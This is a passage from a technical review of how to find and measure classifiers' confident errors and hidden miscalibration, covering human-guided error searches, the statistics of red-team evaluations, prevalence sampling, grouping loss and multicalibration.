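The test does not fully support the first conclusion. For every error in the test, the correct label is the opposite of the one the original classifier gave, so reversing the classifier's labels would separate the two groups perfectly. A new model could do well by learning that reversed rule, even if the errors had nothing else in common. The rule would also be easier to learn from confident errors than from close calls, which could explain why the model trained on the stratified samples did worse. A stricter test would compare the missed hate speech with harmless pages that the classifier also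 labelled benign. If a model could tell those apart, the missed pages would have something in common that the classifier had not learned to detect.

The way people search can also make errors look more alike, because a worker who earns 50 cents for one kind of page has good reason to submit more of that kind.

### Why found errors do not give an error rate

The workers' 27 per cent is not the classifier's error rate on any natural set of pages. Even if the classifier had missed one hateful page in 200 instead of one in 20, it would still have missed about 5,000 per billion pages, and skilled workers might have found as many misses as they did.

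The submissions cannot be used to measure calibration for the same reason. Checking whether a confidence of 0.99 is too high requires counting both the right and the wrong predictions made at 0.99, and the workers had no reason to submit the right ones. The standardized discovery ratio works for the bandit search because the algorithm chose each input before anyone had labelled it. In Beat the Machine, people read the page, decided what the right label was, and submitted the page because the classifier's label was different.

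The pages workers find can still suggest what to measure. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves as one rare form of hate speech. If workers found several pages of this kind, testers could draw a random sample of pages that mention dwarves, hateful or not, and compare the classifier's confidence with its accuracy on them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful outputs from an AI model, can learn from finding a failure or finding none. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other, and calculates how much a test of 520 independent prompts should change the odds between them.

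| Failure rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is good evidence against a high failure rate, but it barely helps distinguish one low rate from another. By the same formula, testers would need about 92,000 random pages without a miss to favour a rate of one miss in 40,000 pages over one in 20,000 by ten to one.

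One failure in the first row favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average. This calculation requires knowing that the test had 520 prompts, and there is no such total for a failure that someone went looking for.

Kaur extends the argument to deliberate searches by asking how often the same search would succeed against a riskier model and a safer one. If it would succeed 90 per cent of the time against the riskier model and 10 per cent against the safer one, one unsuccessful search shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of nine. If it would succeed 90 per cent of the time against both, the result doesn't help testers tell which model they have, so a high success rate alone does not make a search informative. Attenberg and colleagues did not set the same workers against a better hate speech classifier, so there is no second rate to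 compare with their 27 per cent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that success rates from red-teaming can be compared only if they are valid measures of meaningfully comparable quantities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that results can depend heavily on who the testers are, their instructions and the number of rounds. It also warns that finding no problems does not show that the risk is low.

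A single failure can still be enough reason to act. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified case may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it happens. Choosing between two versions of a model, however, requires comparable measurements of both.

### Sampling rare cases without losing the rate

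Testers can look harder for rare cases and still estimate how common they are, provided that they select cases at random with known probabilities. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. Items with more views or a higher risk score have a higher chance of selection, and the estimate then corrects for that chance:

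$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of views of sampled item $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is its chance of selection on each draw. An item with a tenth of the usual chance counts ten times as much.

Stratified sampling can make estimates much more precise. In a simulation with classes of very unequal size, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared random sampling with a sample of 60 cases from each of ten strata, weighted to match the whole population. Over 1,000 repetitions, both methods' estimates of recall (the share of positive cases found) averaged very close to the true value of 0.95, but stratified sampling reduced their spread from 0.034 to 0.014.

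This works less well for confident errors, because those are the cases the risk score gets wrong. Suppose a million pages with equal numbers of views include 10,000 with high risk scores and 990,000 with low ones, and testers draw 500 from each group. If 50 of the sampled high-risk pages contain hate speech, each represents 20 pages, so the estimate is 1,000 hateful pages. Suppose also that 50 of the 990,000 low-risk pages are hateful. The sample has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one of them, but if it does, that page represents 1,980 pages and the estimate nearly triples. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but a single sample usually leaves out the confident misses and occasionally greatly overstates their number.

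*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the best sampling plan would concentrate on the errors, which would require knowing the labels in advance. The paper combines weighting with stratification to protect against uncalibrated scores. Pinterest's system gives every item some chance of selection and flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations.

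Labelling errors by people or models matter more when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of content violates a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. In the earlier sample of 20,000 web pages, a reviewer with the same false-alarm rate would report about 19 harmless pages as missed hate speech, alongside the one real miss.

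The stratified samples in *Beat the Machine* could measure calibration, unlike the workers' submissions, because the pages within each bin were chosen at random, so the accuracy in a bin estimates the classifier's accuracy on all pages with those scores. To calculate the expected calibration error, one would weight each bin by its share of all pages, not its share of the sample. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) uses the same idea to estimate how common a class is. It fits the relation between score and true label on a sample chosen by score, then applies it to the scores of the full dataset.

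### Searches that combine people and algorithms

An algorithm that searches a fixed test set can find only the kinds of error that the set contains, but people can think of new cases. Attenberg and colleagues published a longer version of their study in the *Journal of Data and Information Quality* (2015). In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science about that article, Ipeirotis described asking financial analysts to invent forms of misconduct that a detection system had not yet encountered.

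In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave workers more guidance. They first approximated a text classifier's confident predictions with short rules, such as "a review that contains 'best' and does not contain 'bad' is positive". A worker then saw a text that fitted one of the rules. If the classifier had mislabelled it, the worker reported the error. Otherwise, the worker tried to edit the text so that its true label changed but the rule still applied. For example, a worker could turn praise for the best film of the year into a complaint that the best part was the ending.

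They tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, after deliberately removing a group of texts from the classifiers' training data. Each confident error earned one point, minus the cost of the worker's action. The method scored 68 per cent higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit search on film reviews, 32 per cent higher on food reviews and 69 per cent higher on text messages. Workers wrote a substantial share of the misclassified texts.

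Vandenhof and Law also used a bandit algorithm to choose which rule to show next, but choosing rules at random worked about as well. Showing rules at all mattered much more for the food reviews and text messages, where performance fell sharply without them. It did not fall sharply for the film reviews, where the rules described the classifier's confident predictions poorly. People again created the edited texts to make the classifier fail, so the texts cannot be used to estimate its error rate.

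Google opened a similar search to researchers and developers worldwide in 2020. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the challenge, CATS4ML, in which participants looked for examples that models misclassified with confidence.

More recent work has automated the search. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates questions for language models and groups the failures it finds. Models with higher error rates also had more groups of failures (correlation 0.86). These figures include errors made at any level of confidence, so they do not measure how many confident errors the search found that random testing would have missed. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured that directly.

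Human search also depends on people recognising errors when they see them. Most people can tell that a page is hateful, but a false statement may look just like a true one. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) studied a language model running on users' own devices and found that users could not detect its confident errors. A classifier that used only the features users could see distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

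The model's stated confidence, which averaged about 99 per cent, was no help either. Its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Generating several answers and checking whether they agreed worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.79 on reasoning questions. Answer length, the best of the signals that needed less computation, reached 0.68.

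## Language models with hidden regions of over- and underconfidence

A language model's confidence can match its accuracy overall but be too high or too low on every kind of question it answers. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about well-known people and 500 about obscure people, all with a confidence of 0.80.

| Questions about | Answers | Expected errors | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
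| Well-known people | 500 | 100 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Obscure people | 500 | 100 | 175 | 0.65 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.80 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because the model makes 75 more errors than expected on obscure people and 75 fewer on well-known people, and these cancel out. The calibrated size ratio is exactly 1, and mean confidence on errors is 0.80, no higher than the accuracy. The miscalibration in Gupta and Ramdas's two groups of patients cancelled in the same way. Since all 1,000 answers have the same confidence, no formula that uses only confidence and correctness can distinguish the two halves. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression would leave every confidence at 0.80 for the same reason.

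Anyone who can already tell the two kinds of question apart only has to compute the accuracy of each. Questions are easy to separate by language, for example. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared calibration across more than 100 languages and found that LLaMA3, which was trained mostly in English, was calibrated only in English. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Taking confidence from intermediate layers of the network, chosen separately for each language, improved calibration, but this method requires knowing that language is the division that matters.

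### The miscalibration field

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such regions without knowing in advance what they have in common. They start from a quantity they call the miscalibration field:

$$\delta(x) = E[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's confidence on input $x$, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The field is therefore the true chance of a correct answer minus the confidence, so it is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. In the example, it is +0.15 for well-known people and −0.15 for obscure ones.

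A single answer gives little information about the field. At a confidence of 0.80, the difference $Y - f$ is +0.20 for a correct answer and −0.80 for a wrong one. Only the average over many similar questions comes close to the field. For questions about obscure people, 65% of answers are correct, so the field is 0.65 × 0.20 − 0.35 × 0.80 = −0.15. The hard part is deciding which questions count as similar, which the method learns from labelled data.

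1. Run the language model on labelled questions. For each one, store the difference $Y - f$ and the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt.
2. Train a small network, $\phi$, to turn each hidden state into a list of 128 numbers, which works like a position on a map.
3. For a new input, average the stored differences of the training questions, giving more weight to those nearby on the map.

With $r_i$ for the stored difference of training question $i$, the estimate is

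$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, r_i}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = e^{-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

A training question has a weight of 1 at the same position as the new input, 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, and 0.02 at $2\sigma$. Smooth ECE averages in much the same way, but over answers with similar confidence instead of over similar inputs.

Training adjusts the network $\phi$ to maximize a score, the average of $\hat\delta^2$. If the map mixes questions about well-known and obscure people, the positive and negative differences in each neighbourhood cancel and the score is close to zero. If the map separates the two kinds of question, every local average is close to +0.15 or −0.15 and the score is about 0.0225.

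A useless map can score even higher. If $\phi$ places every training question far from all the others, each local average consists of one answer, and the score is 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.16. That is seven times the score of the correct map, but it comes entirely from chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty whenever the total weight of a question's neighbours falls below 20. They also prove an upper bound on the variance of the estimate that is inversely proportional to this weight. The bound limits the standard deviation to 0.11 when the weight is 20 and to 0.025 when it is 400.

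The researchers choose the width $\sigma$ and the strength of the penalty that give the corrected confidence, $f + \hat\delta$, the lowest Brier score on validation data. The local averages use only training labels, so a test question's own label never affects its estimate.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true field in real data, so the researchers first generated data with a known field. They placed 10,000 points in three clusters and gave each point a confidence. They set the true probability by shifting the logit of the confidence down by 1 in one cluster, up by 1 in another, and not at all in the third. A confidence of 0.73 therefore corresponded to a true probability of 0.50, 0.88 or 0.73, depending on the cluster.

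The reliability diagram for all the points suggested good calibration because the calibration errors in the first two clusters cancelled out. The method used only the positions, confidences and outcomes, without the cluster labels. Its estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on test data.

A harder test used a field that rose and fell in waves across the data. Estimates were worst where the waves were both shallow and close together. A large network trained to predict $Y - f$ directly did much worse than local averaging, and with four or more waves its estimates had almost no correlation with the true field.

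Weak miscalibration also made the settings harder to choose, which makes the method less reliable than it is for strong miscalibration. Across all 25 combinations of wave height and spacing, choosing by the Brier score typically gave a correlation 0.008 below the best available. But with the shallowest waves, the shortfall was 0.41 in one case and 0.56 in another.

### Twelve language models on four benchmarks

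The main study used 12 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, three each from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, and MedMCQA covers medicine. On these, confidence is the probability of the model's preferred answer letter, rescaled so that the letters' probabilities add up to one. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model judges which of two responses a person preferred.

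For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formed an overconfident region from test inputs with an estimated field below −0.05 and an underconfident region from those with an estimated field above 0.05. In 18 pairs, the smooth ECE of the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set.

| Model | Benchmark | Gap | Share of test set in the worse region |
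|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HH-RLHF | 0.132 | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.124 | 41% |
| Gemma-3-1B | MMLU-Pro | 0.110 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MedMCQA | 0.084 | 39% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU | 0.074 | 5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.026 | 23% |

The researchers report that the worse region held an average of 41 per cent of the test examples in those 18 pairs, but their results for the individual pairs average about 26 per cent and range from 0.7 to 48 per cent. A separate summary gives a median of 49.8 per cent, which is higher than any of the 18 individual results. Most of the regions are large by any of these figures, but their typical size is uncertain.

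The smallest region is weak evidence. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, a tenth of which formed the test set, so 0.7 per cent of that set is about eight answers. With so few answers, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 0.11.

To check for chance findings, the researchers repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each of six pairs with moderate or large variation in the field, shuffling the training and validation labels each time. The real gaps ranged from 0.049 to 0.135, and all were larger than the average gaps from shuffled labels, which were close to zero in three pairs.

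Shuffling the labels does not remove all the structure. After shuffling, an answer with a confidence of 0.9 is no more likely to be marked correct than one with 0.4. High-confidence answers are therefore overconfident on the shuffled labels, and the network can learn to separate inputs by confidence. This may be why shuffled labels still produced average gaps of 0.063 and 0.040 for two Qwen models on HH-RLHF, about half the gaps of 0.135 and 0.083 with the real labels.

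A gap between a region's calibration error and the overall error can arise without any hidden division between kinds of input. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.5 and are calibrated, and the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8. The overall calibration error is 0.05 and the error among the 0.9 answers is 0.10, which leaves a gap of 0.05, but an ordinary reliability diagram would show this overconfidence.

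On the judging task, an input can count as underconfident even though the model is overconfident in its own choice, because the researchers measured the probability that people preferred the first response, whichever one the model chose. Suppose the model gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the true figure is 0.3. The field is positive, so the input counts as underconfident, but the model has given 0.9 to the second response, which people prefer only 70 per cent of the time. A model whose probabilities are simply too extreme would therefore show both overconfident and underconfident regions on this task, which supplied seven of the 18 large gaps.

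Other checks support the learned map. Training runs with different random starting points produced estimated fields that had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 with each other, and they agreed on whether the model was over- or underconfident on an input 79 to 91 per cent of the time. The learned map gave a positive gap in 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent when averaging over neighbours in the language model's original hidden states. The original hidden states mostly revealed general overconfidence.

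### Correcting confidence region by region

If the regions reflected nothing more than the confidence score, a method that adjusts only the score should be able to correct them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore compared isotonic regression and temperature scaling with a correction based on the estimated field. Plain addition, $f + \hat\delta$, can produce a probability above 1 or below 0. To avoid this, they move the confidence part of the way towards 0 or 1:

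$$\tilde f = \begin{cases} f - f\,\tanh(\alpha|\hat\delta|) & \text{if } \hat\delta < 0 \\ f + (1-f)\tanh(\alpha|\hat\delta|) & \text{if } \hat\delta \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as $\alpha|\hat\delta|$ grows, and validation data determine the single number $\alpha$.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration over the whole test set, but did so less consistently within the two regions, and they often worsened it on inputs that had been well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both regions, on average over the 12 models, without worsening calibration on those inputs. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worse region was largest where the estimated field varied most. This is better evidence of hidden regions than the gaps, since isotonic regression can correct an error that depends only on confidence.

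The comparison still favours the local correction because the same estimated field defined both the regions and the correction, although the labels used to score the result were new. A test on independently chosen groups, such as the subjects in MMLU-Pro, would be stricter.

The correction formula also cannot calibrate both halves of the opening example with a single value of $\alpha$, even when the estimated field is exactly right. Lowering 0.80 to 0.65 for obscure people requires an $\alpha$ of about 1.3. Raising it to 0.95 for well-known people requires about 6.5, because there is less room above 0.80 than below it. An $\alpha$ of 1.3 would raise the model's confidence on well-known people only to about 0.84, while 6.5 would lower its confidence on obscure people to 0.20.

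The regions are also hard to describe. On MMLU-Pro, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that they contain questions from different subjects. Lakkaraju and colleagues, by contrast, could describe a group of errors as white chihuahuas, which a designer can act on. For the MMLU-Pro regions, a developer can compute the estimated field for a new question but cannot readily tell users which questions to avoid.

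The study covers only base models answering questions with a single correct or preferred option. The researchers chose base models partly because these models' confidences are more spread out and because earlier work found that later training can harm calibration. The results therefore don't show how large such regions are in the chat models that most people use, or in free-text answers.

Most of these regions are also far larger than a rare blind spot, and the penalty that guards against noise makes small ones hard to find. Training processes 1,024 questions at a time, so a kind of question that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data appears about once in each batch. The penalty pushes every question towards neighbours with a total weight of at least 20, about 2 per cent of the batch. A very rare kind of question can reach that total only if it is grouped with other kinds, which dilutes its overconfidence.

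### Grouping loss

Even a calibrated model with the best possible accuracy can have confidences far from the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure this with the grouping loss, which is how much the true probability varies among inputs with the same confidence. It is the part of the refinement error that a better model could remove, and the rest is irreducible. For the two-class Brier score,

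$$\text{Brier} = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2] + E[Q(1-Q)]$$

where $S$ is the confidence, $C$ is the accuracy over all inputs with that confidence, and $Q$ is the true probability for the individual input. In the opening example, if the true probability is the same for every question within each half, the three terms are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375. They add up to the model's Brier score of 0.16. A model that gave 0.95 for well-known people and 0.65 for obscure ones would have a Brier score of 0.1375.

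The true probability of an individual input is usually unknown, but accuracy in a region is easy to estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this to find a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take inputs with similar confidence and use half of them to train a decision tree, which splits the inputs into regions of differing accuracy. They measure each region's accuracy on the other half. If a model's predictions at 0.7 divide into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.01. It may be much higher, because accuracy can also vary within each region.

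Two corrections keep the estimate from being too high. One removes the differences between regions that small samples would produce by chance. The other accounts for binning. In a bin from 0.5 to 1, accuracy varies even for a perfect model, because the confidences vary too.

The researchers applied the method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. On new renditions of the same kinds of object, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, a ConvNeXt network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. A Vision Transformer with slightly better accuracy had less grouping loss. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

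They found the same contrast with BART, a language model they trained to recognise five question topics. It showed grouping loss on five other topics but no sign of it on the five it had learned. The opening example may therefore be more typical of unfamiliar inputs than of a test set that resembles the training data.

Recalibration left the grouping loss of these networks unchanged, because it cannot separate inputs with equal scores. It can increase the grouping loss if it merges different scores into one. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, in one case, ordinary calibration of a language model's confidence lowered the Brier score but raised the estimated grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14, apparently in hundredths. Adjusting confidence separately in subgroups reduced the estimate to zero. The estimate is a lower bound, so variation that the method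 did not detect may remain.

### Multicalibration

Instead of measuring the variation afterwards, a developer can require calibration on particular groups from the start. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced as a standard of fairness, does this for a whole collection of groups at once. Write $x_i$ for the predicted probability of an event for individual $i$ and $p_i$ for the true one. A predictor is multicalibrated on a collection $\mathcal C$, within a tolerance $\alpha$, if for every group $S$ in the collection and every predicted value $v$,

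$$\bigl|\,E[\,p_i \mid i \in S,\; x_i = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

The definition allows exceptions in up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group. If the collection contains the two kinds of question from the opening example, the model fails to meet the definition at a tolerance of 0.10, because its accuracy on each kind differs from its confidence by 0.15.

The groups may overlap, so a person can belong to one defined by age, another by occupation and a third by both. This makes multicalibration stricter than separate calibration on a few broad groups. Suppose half the members of a group will certainly repay a loan and the other half certainly will not. A predictor that gives every member a probability of 0.5 is calibrated on the group but treats reliable borrowers like unreliable ones. Multicalibration rules out this predictor if the reliable half is added to the collection of groups.

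The definition cannot cover every possible group, because one such group is the people for whom the prediction turned out to be wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit it to groups that a simple computation can identify from the available data, such as those defined by four attributes or by a small decision tree. In the earlier example, that would allow "white animals" but not "white dogs".

To make a predictor multicalibrated, their algorithm corrects one group at a time.

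1. Sort the predictions in each group by value, rounding so that there are only a limited number of values.
2. Use labelled data to look for a group and a value at which the average outcome is too far from the prediction.
3. Shift those predictions by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group in the collection has such a discrepancy.

In the example, the first correction raises the confidence on well-known people from 0.80 to 0.95. This affects half the predictions, so the Brier score falls by 0.5 × 0.15², from 0.16 to about 0.149. The second correction lowers the confidence on obscure people to 0.65 and the score to 0.1375. When groups overlap, correcting one can disturb the calibration of another, so the algorithm may return to the same group several times. It must eventually stop because each correction reduces the distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, which cannot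 fall below zero. For the same reason, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy.

New inputs need the same corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) recorded every correction and applied them all, in order, to each new prediction.

The cost in labelled data can be high. If $\gamma$ is the share of the population in the smallest group, the number of labels that guarantees success is at most of the order of

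$$\frac{\log |\mathcal C|}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}$$

Adding more groups raises the bound on the number of labels only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 45. Protecting a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, instead of one that makes up 10 per cent, multiplies it by 1,000. The bound is for the worst case, and real data may need fewer labels, but it grows fastest with small groups and tight tolerances, the conditions that matter for a rare blind spot.

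Searching for violations also takes time proportional to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty in general, because finding a miscalibrated group in a large collection is about as hard as the well-known learning problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on labels that no simple rule fits well.

### When the extra steps are unnecessary

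Ordinary training may already remove much of the miscalibration within groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the fact that correcting this miscalibration lowers the loss. If a simple correction for some group would still lower a trained network's loss, a slightly larger network could have included it. A network close to the lowest loss possible for its size should therefore have few such corrections left. The proof assumes an idealised form of training, so it does not guarantee the result for networks trained in practice.

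In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration algorithms on five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, such as older people with a high school education or online comments that mention Muslims. They ran the algorithms more than 45,000 times and recorded the largest smooth ECE in any group.

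On the tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated on the groups too. The following results compare ordinary training with Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm and with isotonic regression on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending with about 10,000 examples.

| Model | Worst group, ordinary training | After multicalibration | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
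| Simple neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The multicalibration algorithm did not improve the neural network or the random forest. It greatly improved naive Bayes, which was badly calibrated at first, but isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement without using the groups. Only the support vector machine clearly needed the multicalibration algorithm.

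The figure of 0.104 and the accuracy of 0.835 are the same for every model. The researchers varied how much of the training data they held back for the algorithm, up to all of it. The settings with the best validation results probably left no data for training the original models, so the algorithm produced the same predictor each time. The neural network lost about three percentage points of accuracy as a result.

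One tabular dataset, HMDA, was an exception, as multicalibration lowered the worst group's error there by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. For the neural network, it worked best with 40 per cent of the training data held back, although accuracy was highest with 10 per cent. Hansen and colleagues suggest that HMDA is a harder task on which ordinary training gave poorer calibration.

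The multicalibration algorithm helped more with images and text, in five of six experiments. For a Vision Transformer on images of tissue, the worst group's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02, and for a ResNet on Amazon reviews it fell from 0.094 to 0.047. Isotonic regression lowered the ResNet's error only to 0.078. On online comments, isotonic regression did better, lowering the worst group's error for DistilBERT, a small language model, from 0.060 to 0.032, while multicalibration lowered it to 0.043.

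Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and worked best with large amounts of data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the repeated rounding of predictions to a fixed set of values. Someone with a small dataset would usually do better to train the model on more of the data and then try isotonic regression.

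These results apply only to the groups that Hansen and colleagues listed. They repeated the tabular experiments with a second list and reached much the same conclusions, but both lists contained only features that people would think to check. They also point out that almost any imperfect model is miscalibrated on some group, such as the inputs it gets wrong. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose regions cut across the subjects in MMLU-Pro.

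Groups are harder to choose for language models, because questions do not come with attributes such as age or income. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a model's written reasoning to build multicalibrated predictors of whether its answers are reliable. It also cites evidence that models can leave relevant information out of their written reasoning, which groups based on the text alone would miss.

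## Tabular classifiers searched for clusters of confident errors

Tabular data describe each case by a row of measured values, such as a person's age, occupation and working hours. This makes it fairly easy to identify similar cases and look for groups in which confident errors cluster. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) searched seven two-class datasets for such clusters. On Adult, a set of census records, reviewing the fifth of predictions that the method ranked as most suspicious caught 73 per cent of the confident errors, compared with 11 per cent for the best earlier method tested. These figures don't establish that the method found a blind spot, because a perfectly calibrated model with no blind spots could produce much the same results.

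### The trust score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed the earlier method, the trust score, as an alternative to a model's own confidence. The score measures whether a new case lies closer to training cases of the predicted class than to those of any other class.

1. In each class, find the distance from every training case to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Drop a chosen share of the cases with the largest distances, since these may be outliers.
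2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining case of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

If a filter labels an email "spam", and the nearest spam email is at distance 2 but the nearest ordinary email is at distance 1, the trust score is 1/2, or 0.5. Any score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour rule would have chosen a different label. The score can rank predictions, but calibration doesn't apply to it because it is a ratio of distances, not a probability.

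Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small tabular datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than the models' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. The score gave little or no improvement on three image datasets. They describe the result on one of these, CIFAR-100, as essentially negative.

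They also prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a low enough score means the model probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. The model may still be right, because even the best possible classifier makes errors where classes overlap.

The choice of distance strongly affects whether trust scores reveal blind spots. If noses and whiskers count as much as colour, a white dog lies near the black dogs in the training set, and the label "cat" gets a low trust score. Jiang and colleagues also allow distances computed from a network's internal features. If the network has learned to rely on colour, the white dog could lie among the white cats by that measure, and the score would be high.

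A later method, NeighborAgg, combines a case's neighbours with the classifier's output. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) reports that, in an example with credit-card defaults, NeighborAgg generally lowered the score of misclassified cases, most sharply where the data were dense.

### Three kinds of signal

Cenacchi and colleagues expected confident errors to cluster where a model's confidence is very high but has little support. They left the classifier unchanged and computed ten signals, grouped into three families, for each prediction.

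- **Certainty** consists of the confidence $c$, the margin $2c-1$, and the entropy, which is highest when the two classes are equally likely.
- **Support** measures how far the case is from the average training case, and how far its nearest training cases agree with one another.
- **Stability** measures how much the prediction changes when the case moves slightly towards its neighbours. If a person is 40 and a neighbour in the data is 50, the method tries ages of 41, 42 and 43, and shifts every other value in the same proportions. It records how far the probability moves and how often the label changes.

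Label agreement, one of the support signals, is the share of neighbours that have their most common label, whatever label the model predicted. If the model labels an email "spam" and all the email's neighbours are ordinary emails, label agreement is perfect, but the trust score would flag the email.

The researchers turned the signals into three rankings. A fixed formula adds up confidence, instability and lack of support, using weights chosen in advance. A simpler formula uses only stability. The learned ranking is a logistic regression trained on labelled validation data to predict whether the classifier got a case wrong with confidence of at least 0.90.

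### How many confident errors the rankings caught

For each dataset, Cenacchi and colleagues chose the best of several standard classifiers and averaged the results over four runs. Their main measure is the share of confident errors that fall in the top 20 per cent of a ranking. Reviewing a random 20 per cent of the predictions would catch 0.20 of these errors on average.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | Share caught | Best new ranking | Share caught |
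|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Trust score | 0.108 | Learned | 0.728 |
| Bank Marketing | Trust score | 0.212 | Learned | 0.740 |
| MiniBooNE | Trust score | 0.314 | Learned | 0.669 |
| Nomao | Trust score | 0.654 | Stability | 0.728 |
| Magic Telescope | Beta calibration | 0.075 | Learned | 0.221 |
| Spambase | Trust score | 0.468 | Stability | 0.437 |
| Phoneme | Isotonic regression | 0.511 | Learned | 0.333 |

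The gains on Adult, Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE are far too large to be due to chance. On Nomao, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement includes zero. On Magic Telescope, the new ranking beat the earlier methods, but about a third of random selections would have done as well.

The earlier methods caught more on the last two datasets. The evidence for Spambase is mixed, because the stability ranking had the better AUROC for separating confident errors from all other predictions (0.76 against 0.69). Phoneme is weak evidence either way, because it had so few confident errors that the interval for the difference runs from −0.67 to 0.33. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It gives the learned ranking 0.221 on Magic Telescope in one table and 0.345 in another, and its best result on Phoneme is higher than the figure for any of the three rankings.

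### Regions of input or a band of scores

To find out which signals mattered, the researchers retrained the learned ranking on the three strongest datasets with some of the signals left out.

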